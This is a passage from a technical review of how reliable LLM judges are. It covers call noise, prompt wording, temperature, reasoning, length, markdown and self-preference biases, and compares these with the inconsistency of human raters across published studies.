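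The uncorrected wording estimate would have missed the change. It was 0.0546 at both temperatures because the fall in call noise cancelled the rise in the real wording effect. Comparing single calls under different wordings would have suggested an improvement, since agreement rose from 57% to 71%. Messing, whose decomposition is described below, makes the related point that temperature zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it.

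Gemma 4 started with much less call noise, which fell by 0.045. Its wording component rose by 0.014, and its order component hardly changed (0.058 to 0.063).

With four repeats, the most cautious intervals for the change in the wording component include zero, but later experiments give much stronger evidence that the increases are real. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with fresh calls, the wording component rose by 0.045 for Qwen and 0.012 for Gemma, with narrow intervals. In their tests on 320 new pairs and 24 new wordings, it rose by 0.026 to 0.042 for Qwen and 0.007 to 0.011 for Gemma, and every interval was above zero.

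The temperature may also explain a gap between the two research teams' results. Two different wordings from a set of five disagree more often than two random draws from that set, because the draws are sometimes the same wording. Multiplying the 0.045 loss on chatbot responses by 4/5 corrects for this and gives 0.036 for the wording and interaction components combined, compared with 0.012 to 0.028 in the table of five judges. Most of the judges in that table ran at a temperature of 1 and nearly all those of Bellibatlu and colleagues at zero, so the mechanism predicts a gap in this direction, though the two sets of judges and pairs also differ.

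Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made Qwen's labels more repeatable without making them worse on average. For groups of four calls, their squared error against the reference label fell from 0.485 to 0.341. Gemma's error barely changed.

### Reasoning and worked examples

Feng and colleagues tested how written reasoning affects Gemma 4 31B as a judge, using 32 pairs from RewardBench 2, 48 wordings, both orders and two repeats. The judge either answered directly or first reasoned for up to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning raised call noise from 0.013 to 0.093. The estimated error against the reference label still fell, because reasoning also moved the judge's average verdict closer to the correct one, which reduced the error by more than the extra noise increased it.

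The evidence that reasoning raises call noise is stronger than the evidence that it lowers error. The rise in call noise held up when the researchers allowed for a different choice of pairs, and on 80 new pairs reasoning raised it by 0.053, with an interval from 0.022 to 0.084. The fall in error is only a point estimate from 32 pairs. Still, a developer who chose between the two settings by repeatability alone would turn reasoning off and might get worse labels.

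On 152 pairs, Qwen's order component rose from 0.098 with six paraphrased instructions to 0.167 with six versions that included worked examples, while its wording component fell from 0.003 to close to zero. Feng and colleagues call this comparison exploratory. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found instead that three examples made GPT-4 more consistent when the order of the answers was swapped, so the effect of examples on position bias probably depends on the judge and on the examples.

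### Adding the choice of judge

Feng and colleagues break down the sources of disagreement for one judge at a time. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also treats the choice of judge as a source of error. One test case is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three judges decided whether each of 141 chatbot responses was safe, using several prompt wordings and temperatures and repeated calls. Messing then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much of the variance came from each source.

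| Source of variance in the safety ratings | Share |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Some responses are less safe than others in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| A wording affects different judges differently | 12.4% |
| A wording affects all judges alike | Under 0.5% |

The last figure is small, but it understates the effect of wording because it covers only shifts that the judges share. If a wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the effects cancel in the average and are counted in the 12.4% instead. A developer who uses a single judge gets both kinds of shift.

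Messing's shares also can't be compared directly with those of Feng and colleagues, because Messing's describe the variance of the benchmark's average score, while Feng and colleagues' describe the disagreement between individual verdicts. Call noise is a large component of Messing's individual ratings, but it averages out over hundreds of calls and accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score. A training dataset consists of individual labels, so the figures from Feng and colleagues are more relevant for training data.

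The judge's strictness doesn't cancel in this way, and the usual error bars don't include it. In Messing's safety test and a second test on political ideology, standard errors that left out the choice of judge and wording were 53–70% too small. Messing projects that three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one wording. Five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and reduce the standard error by only a further 5%.

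However, only three judges were used, and they labeled single responses as safe or unsafe, 94% of which were safe. A judge's overall strictness would matter less in a direct comparison of two responses, because it applies to both, but disagreements about particular responses would remain.

### Do the rewordings mean the same thing?

Every wording effect in these studies depends on the assumption that the instructions are equivalent. If two versions differ slightly in meaning, a judge that changes its verdict may be answering both correctly, as happened with the reversed YES in the withdrawn benchmark.

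Nobody had people check this independently for the current experiments. Feng and colleagues ran 216 automated checks and leave human review for future work. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to confirm that paired instructions request the same set of answers with the same meaning. A model also approved every pair, but they discarded that result because the check relied on the code that had generated the instructions. They also found differences that their program can't correct. In the passage-relevance task, the query starts 46% of the way through one version of the instructions and 9% through another, and the reading difficulty of paired versions can differ by almost four school grades.

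A difference in meaning is unlikely to explain two of the wording effects. In the temperature experiment, 12 of the 48 wordings consist of the same five sentences in different orders. With these 12 alone, Qwen's and Gemma's wording components still rose when the temperature fell. In the comparison where only headings and separators changed, Gemma-3 still had a wording component of 0.018, a typical shift of about nine percentage points.

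The intervals also treat the wordings as fixed, so they describe what would happen with new calls or new pairs but not with new wordings. Researchers tend to generate similar variants. In an earlier version of the paper, Messing explains that Claude wrote the variants and that they are probably more alike than instructions from different researchers would be, so the estimated effect of wording is a lower bound.

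The studies also cover a narrow range of judges. Feng and colleagues ran the temperature experiment on two open models and the reasoning experiment on one, and the 25 judges of Bellibatlu and colleagues include none from OpenAI. Qwen's wording component rose three times as much as Gemma's, so measuring the effect for any other judge requires testing that judge at the temperature and reasoning setting the developer plans to use.

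## Length, style and authorship: biases that swapping cannot reveal

A judge that always prefers the longer response, or the one it wrote itself, passes the repeat and swap tests, because neither test changes the responses. The log-odds model of Zhang and colleagues can include such a lean if we split their preference strength into parts:

The log-odds model of Zhang and colleagues can include such a lean if we split their preference strength into parts:

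$$\ell = s + c\,\Delta L + a \pm 2\beta$$

As before, $\ell$ is the log-odds that the judge picks response 1 and $2\beta$ is the effect of position. The new term $s$ is how much better the judge finds the substance of response 1, $\Delta L$ is how much longer that response is, and $c$ is how strongly the judge favours length. The last new term, $a$, is a bonus for the judge's own writing, positive if it wrote response 1 and negative if it wrote response 2.

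Suppose response 1 is worse ($s = -1$) but much longer ($c\,\Delta L = 3$), and the judge has no position bias and wrote neither response. The judge picks response 1 in 88% of comparisons, whichever response comes first. Cutting response 1 to the length of response 2 without changing its substance would lower that share to 27%.

Detecting this bias therefore requires an edit of this kind or a reference label. Both are harder than swapping, because longer answers and a strong model's own answers are often better.

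### Padded lists and length-controlled win rates

In Zheng and colleagues' padded-list test, Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%). All three judges correctly rated identical answers as ties. But repeating a list makes an answer worse as well as longer, so a judge could pass this test by detecting the repetition and still favour answers with less obvious padding.

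AlpacaEval had a related problem, because developers could raise a chatbot's win rate just by making its answers longer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, proposed a statistical correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the benchmark fits a regression for each chatbot that predicts the judge's preference from the chatbot, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

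$$\log\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} = m + d_i + b\,\Delta L_i$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer to instruction $i$, $m$ is the chatbot's strength, $d_i$ is the effect of the instruction and $\Delta L_i$ is how much longer the chatbot's answer is than the baseline's. The benchmark then sets $\Delta L_i$ to zero and averages the predicted probabilities. If the log-odds for an instruction are 0.5 and length contributes 0.3 of that, the win probability falls from 62% to 55%.

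The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had rewarded length more than the Arena's voters did. However, the regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail. According to a 2024 analysis described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, setting the length difference to zero also removes some credit that the longer answers deserve.

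### A correlation near zero

*Reliability without Validity* measured verbosity bias without editing any responses. For each of 21 judges, the researchers calculated the correlation on MT-Bench between the verdict and the difference in length between the two responses. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103, with the highest for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers conclude that verbosity no longer needs special attention when a judge compares pairs under standard instructions, but they caution that they used only one set of instructions and one measure of length.

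A correlation like this combines the judge's length bias with any real relationship between length and quality, and the two can cancel out. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labelled winner is the longer response in only 40.3% of RewardBench pairs. A judge that picked the longer response half the time would show almost no correlation with length, but it would have to be wrong on at least 16% of the pairs where the shorter response is the labelled winner.

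The values are also surprisingly low for MT-Bench. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that uses only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, and it matched 67.4% of the benchmark's human votes. The 21 judges matched 79–85% of the votes that weren't ties. If the judges' disagreements with people were unrelated to surface features, the judges would agree with the predictor about 61% of the time, a correlation of about 0.2. This is only a rough guide because the predictor uses more than length, but 0.2 is twenty times the largest reported value.

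The values are even smaller than chance would usually produce. If length and verdict were unrelated, a sample of this size would typically give correlations of 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction, but the 21 reported values average 0.003. The judges all saw the same pairs, so their results aren't independent, but a plausible cause is a calculation that cancels out the effect of length. The researchers showed each pair in both orders. If they recorded which response won but measured length by position, each pair would count once with a positive length difference and once with a negative one. Even a strong preference for longer responses would then produce a correlation of almost zero. The published definition doesn't rule this out.

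### Changing only the length

Soumik (2026), in a different paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, tested five of the same judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, which were about 2.8 times as long as the originals and were meant to add elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should declare a tie, so each judge's score is the share of pairs on which it preferred the longer version minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one.

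| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict, MT-Bench | Net preference for the expanded version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The correlations do not show the differences between judges that appear after editing. The negative scores for GPT-4o and Claude represent net differences of only two and six pairs, so they may be due to chance, but the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be explained that way. The studies also used different instructions, which could explain part of the gap.

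Soumik's first calculation counted a preference for the first position as a preference for length, because the longer version came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. This mistake is easy to make in such an experiment. The figures above come from a corrected calculation that checks which version was longer.

In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge that favored longer answers regardless of content would also do well on these pairs, so they are informative only alongside the expansions. Together, the two sets suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o reward extra length only when it adds content.

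Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added the same harmless, generic text to answers in LLMBar. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) and about 0.13 for four MiniMax models, so padding still affected the stronger judges, but much less.

### Is the longer version really no better?

Every editing experiment depends on the edit leaving quality unchanged, and people don't always agree that it did. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes one way to check. Six graduate students compared 250 lengthened answers with the originals on four dimensions, with three students rating each pair.

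Chen and colleagues set a stricter condition and dropped their length edits, which did not meet it. They asked three annotators whether an edited scientific sentence claimed more than its evidence supported, and kept only the types of edit on which pairs of annotators agreed at least 75% of the time. Pairs agreed 69% of the time on padded sentences and 40% on sentences with added elaboration, compared with at least 97% on changes in formatting, tone or word order.

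Part of the problem was that the model producing the edits had padded the text with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but make a claim of their own. In the first batch of 46 items, a majority of the annotators judged that the edit had changed the claim in 67.4% of cases. A program that blocked such phrases cut this to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed. One of them thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim, and the other two almost never did. A judge that prefers an elaborated answer may, like that annotator, be treating the added precision as a different claim.

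Another approach avoids editing by using natural pairs that people rated as equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) does this for spoken chatbot replies and finds that every model it tested prefers the longer reply. But if the raters themselves like longer replies, a tie may mean that the longer reply was slightly worse in other ways.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that AI judges and people gave six chatbots. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also overrated some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers did not conclude that self-preference exists.

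A judge may choose its own answer because it recognises its writing, finds the phrasing familiar, can't see its own mistakes, or because the answer is better. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued for recognition in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They found that models better at recognising their own outputs also favoured them more strongly, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Wataoka and colleagues, also in 2024, argued for familiarity, meaning that judges prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually both recognisable and predictable to it, so a correlation between recognition and self-preference can't show which of the two matters.

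Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make answers harder to recognise. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, as the recognition account predicts, although clumsy synonyms could also have made the answers slightly worse. When they removed the stylistic differences more thoroughly, self-preference returned. They suggest that models can recognise their answers by content as well as style. Alternatively, the judge may simply prefer the content of its own answers.

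A judge that fails to see mistakes can also seem to prefer its own answers. If it gets a maths problem wrong, it will probably find its own wrong answer convincing, but it might find the same answer just as convincing from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for judges' uncertainty on hard questions. Chae and colleagues report that this uncertainty accounted for almost 90% of the measured effect. The remainder varied between judges. On a set of maths problems, the correction reduced the measured self-preference of Llama 3.3 70B from 29.4% to 4.4%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it fell from 46.6% to 18.9%, still clearly above zero.

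### Hiding the author, then lying about it

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from their experiment by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. Each of ten models chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same ten models judged each selection, scoring it from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

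With authorship hidden, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After the researchers fitted a model that accounts for each judge's strictness and each selection's quality, self-preference across all ten judges was still 0.18 points. It dropped to 0.003 when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything similar scores. A judge that scores this way will appear to overrate its own selections if the other judges score them poorly.

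However, individual judges can still be biased when the average is near zero. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, the average effect was not significant, but its standard deviation across judges was between 0.41 and 0.63 points, depending on the quality scored. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others mark them down, and these biases would cancel out in the average, as opposite position biases did in the swap tests.

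In the second experiment, the researchers showed each judge a selection labelled as either its own or another language model's. The label was false half the time. They used pairs of selections that the judge had scored nearly equally in the first experiment. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with the other label, whoever had made it. Most judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for its "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others.

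In an earlier experiment, Saraf and colleagues used real model names, and the name "Claude" raised scores from several judges. Chae and colleagues left out names so that a model's reputation could not affect the scores.

They repeated the labelling test on 90 research proposals after another model rewrote them all in a similar style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

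These results show that what a judge is told about authorship can change its scores. They are weaker evidence about the usual case, where the judge sees unlabelled text. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity can't explain much, because in the first experiment judges didn't favour their own selections on average, even though those should have been the most familiar to them. But the sentences were ready-made, so the experiment didn't test whether judges prefer their own phrasing. Developers can avoid the label effect by leaving authors' names out of the input. For unlabelled text, there isn't enough evidence to say whether recognition or familiar phrasing causes the remaining self-preference.

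### Formatting

Soumik also tested formatting, using pairs of answers that had the same content but only one of which used markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and bullet points. Soumik balanced the order so that position could not explain the result. The net preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. No judge's position bias exceeded 0.04.

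Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to measure human preferences precisely, but the gap between these two people and most of the judges is large.

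Soumik also applied the rule that calls a pair a tie if the verdict changes after a swap. As expected, this had little effect on the preference for markdown, which changed by at most 0.06. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the preference more, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

### Edits that should change the verdict

Every edit so far has tested whether a judge ignores something it should ignore. A judge that gave every response the same score would pass all these tests, so Chen and colleagues also made edits that should change the verdict.

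Their seven judges assessed whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, such as from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more confident, such as by deleting "may". Three annotators decided which edits made the claim too strong. Each judge then scored the sentences, and the researchers converted the scores into verdicts with a cut-off that kept the judge's verdict the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

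On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't matter but changed it on only 31.9% of those that should. The 31.9% includes some random changes, because verdicts also changed on about 5.5% of the harmless edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict on 56.1% of the meaningful edits. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict on 97.9% of the harmless edits but changed it on just 9.3% of the meaningful ones.

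The judges noticed more often when a claim had become broader (38.3%) than when it had become more confident (26.2%). Removing a cautious word such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time. These judges were mostly small, inexpensive models and the task was narrow, so larger judges may do better on ordinary chatbot answers.

Comparing verdicts with a reference label doesn't necessarily reveal this weakness, because a judge can match many labels from surface features alone. RewardBench keeps winning responses no longer than losing ones to prevent this, but Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter response matches 59.7% of the labels. On RM-Bench, which presents each pair at three levels of styling, their surface-feature predictor matched only 54.7%.

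The table lists which test detects each kind of error. The entries for position bias and wording effects apply when the researcher has subtracted the disagreement between repeated calls.

| Error | Repeat the call | Swap the order | Reword the instructions | Edit the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call noise | Yes | Mixed with position bias | Mixed with wording effect | Mixed with the effect of the edit |
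| Position bias | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wording effect | No | No | Yes | No |
| Verbosity bias | No | No | Only if the lean depends on the wording | Yes, if people agree that the added text changes nothing |
| Preference for formatting | No | No | Only if the lean depends on the wording | Yes, by adding or removing markdown |
| Self-preference | No | No | Only if the lean depends on the wording | Partly, because rewriting can also change quality |
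| Effect of an author label | No | No | Only if the lean depends on the wording | Yes, by changing only the label |
| Missing a change that matters | No | No | No | Yes, with edits that should change the verdict |

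## How human raters' errors compare

People also sometimes give different verdicts when they judge the same pair twice, and they favour some responses for reasons that have little to do with quality. These errors matter because developers compare AI judges with human raters before replacing the raters, and usually use human votes as the reference label. But many published comparisons measure one kind of error in humans and a different kind in models.

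### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), divide the variation between people who judge the same cases into three parts. Level noise is a difference in averages, as when one teacher marks every essay more harshly than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people react to particular cases. One teacher might forgive poor spelling in an imaginative essay, for example, while another doesn't. Occasion noise is a change in one person's judgment of the same case from one day to the next. (The book counts occasion noise as the passing part of pattern noise, but it helps to keep them apart here.)

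Call noise is the AI judge's equivalent of occasion noise, and repeating the same call measures only that. Disagreement between two people can come from level, pattern or occasion noise. Level noise mostly cancels when people choose between two responses, because a strict rater is strict with both. It matters again if they can declare ties, because some people do so much more readily than others.

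The arithmetic of the swap test applies here too. Let $p_r$ and $p_s$ be the probabilities that two people, $r$ and $s$, pick response 1 on a given pair. Then

$$\text{disagreement between } r \text{ and } s = \text{their average disagreement with themselves} + (p_r - p_s)^2$$

Suppose one person picks response 1 90% of the time and a second person picks it 10% of the time. Each disagrees with themselves on 18% of repeats, but they disagree with each other 82% of the time. An AI judge with $p = 0.9$ also disagrees with itself on 18% of repeats. Comparing the judge's 18% with the 82% between the two people would make people seem far less consistent, although all three are equally consistent.

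Yagubyan makes a milder version of this comparison, setting the AI judges' 86% consistency with themselves beside the 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench and the 66% on Chatbot Arena. Those human figures should be compared with the 76% agreement between the two AI judges, which lies between them. The 86% should be compared with how often one person repeats their own verdict.

Not all stable differences between people are errors. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) splits the variation in human ratings into differences of interpretation, rater error and the effect of forced choice. Forced choice matters when a rater finds more than one answer acceptable but may give only one. A person who thinks two responses are equally good could pick a different one each time without making a mistake.

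### The same person, asked twice

Researchers rarely ask people to judge the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one such test. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on the participant's stored personal details and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

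Participants preferred the same response both times on 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0%). They preferred it again in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. They could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes were presumably to a tie rather than to the other response. Treating the 75 judgments as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 78% for the overall rate, and with so small a sample, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

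If strong preferences recur only 73.9% of the time, even a judge that always knew which response each person usually prefers would miss some of their individual votes. By the same reasoning as for the minority share, it would match between 74% and 85% of them. An AI judge that received the same personal details matched 59.6% of the strong preferences, so the participants' inconsistency can explain some of its errors but probably not all.

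People appear more consistent in other evidence. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals. Agreement between different annotators was much weaker, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity. This suggests that most of the noise came from differences between annotators. However, one point is a lenient margin on a five-point scale, and people may judge similarity more consistently than preference.

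Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. They found 683 cases in which one annotator had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these cases (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of such cases. Both figures can be right if a few consistent annotators supplied most of the repeats, or if the median leaves out annotators who were never inconsistent.

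In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were the same, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

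These changes in scores don't necessarily change the preference labels. If a rater in a generous mood scores both responses 20 points higher, the preferred response stays the same. The 75 repeated comparisons are better evidence of the effect on labels, despite the small sample.

### When human noise has a direction

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100 and an equivalent request at 0. The researchers interpret this as sensitivity to surface wording. The comparison resembles an edit test on people, because the wording of the judged text changed while the question stayed the same.

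The inconsistent raters were also more lenient. Raters with below-median inconsistency rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that human inconsistency is not symmetric noise around a common average. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

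The limits of the scale could explain some of the link between high ratings and consistency, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Random error also tends to lower ratings near the top of the scale because they have little room to rise. If a person considers a prompt a 95 but answers carelessly one time in five, with careless scores averaging 50, their average rating will be 86, a consistent lean towards leniency caused by carelessness alone.

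The same thing happens with preference labels. If people really prefer model A's response on 90% of pairs but reverse their choice at random 10% of the time, A wins only 82% of the recorded comparisons. Random reversals pull every win rate towards 50%, though they don't change which model is ahead. Removing raters can also change a majority verdict simply because fewer votes remain, so the 18.6% isn't evidence that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves a trained reward model.

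### AlpacaFarm's bias and variance

The idea that models are more consistent than people but more biased draws heavily on an early measurement by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) in *AlpacaFarm*. They wanted to simulate human raters cheaply with the language models of the time, so they measured how the two differed. They defined variance as how often one vote differs from the majority of three other votes from the same source, and bias as how often the majority of four simulated votes differs from the majority of four human votes.

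| Source of the votes | Variance | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.34–0.35 | 0, by definition |
| One GPT-4 prompt at temperature zero | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Pool of 13 simulated raters | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The same pool with a quarter of the votes flipped at random | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Every individual simulated rater had a variance below 0.2, which was too consistent, so Dubois and colleagues built the pool. Chatbots they trained on GPT-4's votes didn't show the over-optimisation that appeared with human votes, where continued training against a reward model eventually makes the responses worse.

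In the terms of *Noise*, the different raters in the pool imitate differences between people, and the random flips imitate occasion noise. Five of the 13 raters used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used an older OpenAI model. Their instructions and worked examples also varied, and the researchers told one GPT-4 rater to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. Most of the variation in the pool came from the choice of model, which fits the later finding that judges from different companies apply different standards.

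The human and GPT-4 figures in the variance column measure different things. The human figure combines differences between people with each person's inconsistency, while the GPT-4 figure comes from repeating one prompt. The pool's 0.26 is more comparable to the human 0.34, though the pool's variety depends on which models and prompts the researchers chose. The human figure is also probably lower than it would be for the general public, because Dubois and colleagues recruited 34 crowdworkers and kept only the 16 whose verdicts matched the researchers' own more than 70% of the time.

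The bias column has a similar problem. People have a bias of zero only because the researchers compared the human majority with itself, and a second group of four people wouldn't match the first perfectly. If one person differs from the majority of three others 34% of the time, two separate groups of four would reach different majorities on 28% to 34% of pairs (with tied votes settled at random). The figure is 28% if disagreement is spread evenly over the pairs, and 34% if it is concentrated in pairs that people can't choose between. GPT-4's bias of 0.33 is within this range, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 was more biased than another group of people would have been.

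The differences between the simulated raters are also too small to interpret. Random flips should push the pool's bias up towards 0.5, the value for random choices, but the estimate fell from 0.38 to 0.35. That fall is probably due to chance, and the gap between 0.35 and GPT-4's 0.33 is even smaller. The later package *alpaca eval* includes 650 examples, each judged by four people. With that many pairs, an estimate near 0.35 would have a standard error of about 0.02.

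### Order, length and appearance

People may also have a position bias, but the evidence is limited. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators chose the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. The researchers suggest two explanations, which the data don't distinguish: annotators might remember the response they read last more vividly, or stronger models might have written more of the second responses.

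They call the human bias small compared with the 25% to 75% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 and Claude on answers of nearly equal quality. But on the more varied pairs that Shi and colleagues used, GPT-4o was more biased than these annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less biased.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot answers in many languages, is one of the few to run the swap test on both people and an AI judge. The researchers repeated a random 10% of the comparisons with the two answers swapped. On average, the people and the AI judge each gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90% of the time, so neither position bias nor noise can have been large. The difference from the 68.0% agreement after three days could come from the task, the length of the delay or the choice of pairs.

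The same researchers found that when human annotators had marked both answers as hallucinated (containing invented information), the AI judge still picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time.

Evidence of a preference for length is stronger. On AlpacaFarm's pairs, people chose the longer response 62% of the time and the simulated raters 64%. People chose the response with a list 69% of the time, and the simulated raters 63%. Some of the chosen responses may have been better for other reasons. But if human votes are the reference, the simulated raters' weaker preference for lists counts as an error, even if some of the lists added nothing.

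In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024) tested people and AI judges with edited answers. Fake references and rich formatting influenced both, according to the summary in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes the study as also finding a vulnerability to overlooking misinformation. A fake reference makes an answer look better supported without adding any support, so its influence is easier to call a bias than a preference for length is.

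Other comparisons have found differences between people and models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that Saito and colleagues (2023) found that language models prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. *Faithful or Fabricated?* cites a study in which AI judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty and people did not. In Soumik's small formatting test, most of the AI judges chose markdown more often than people did. Models therefore seem to share several human biases, and some models have stronger versions of them.

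### Are models steadier but more biased?

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compares people with two recent AI judges on the same 150 pairs of research ideas. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie when both ideas won equally often. The table gives how often two raters reached the same verdict and how often they picked opposite winners. The last column covers the remaining pairs, where one rater declared a tie and the other picked a winner.

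| Raters compared | Same verdict | Opposite winners | Only one declared a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 44.0% | 10.0% | 46.0% |
| A person and GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.7% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| A person and Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0% | 7.3% | 27.7% |
| The two AI judges | 82.0% | 6.7% | 11.3% |

People disagreed mainly about when to call a tie, which is a form of level noise. They picked opposite winners only slightly more often than the two AI judges did. The 95% interval for how often people gave the same verdict is wide, from 30% to 58%, but it doesn't overlap with the judges' interval of 78.7% to 84.7%. Part of the judges' higher agreement comes from combining two calls into each verdict.

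Each AI judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar result after repeating the labelling from 14 published studies. In the seven studies where people agreed least, the average alpha between people was 0.28, and the alpha between people and each model except the oldest was 0.29 to 0.44. In the other seven, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and the alpha between people and those same models was 0.47 to 0.64.

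A model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make a different kind of error. Suppose each person picks the generally preferred response 80% of the time on every pair. Two people then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An AI judge that never changes its verdict and picks the generally preferred response on 80% of pairs also agrees with a randomly chosen person 68% of the time. The people's errors are random, so another person would often correct them, but the judge would repeat its errors on the same pairs. A judge that picked the preferred response on every pair would agree with a random person 80% of the time.

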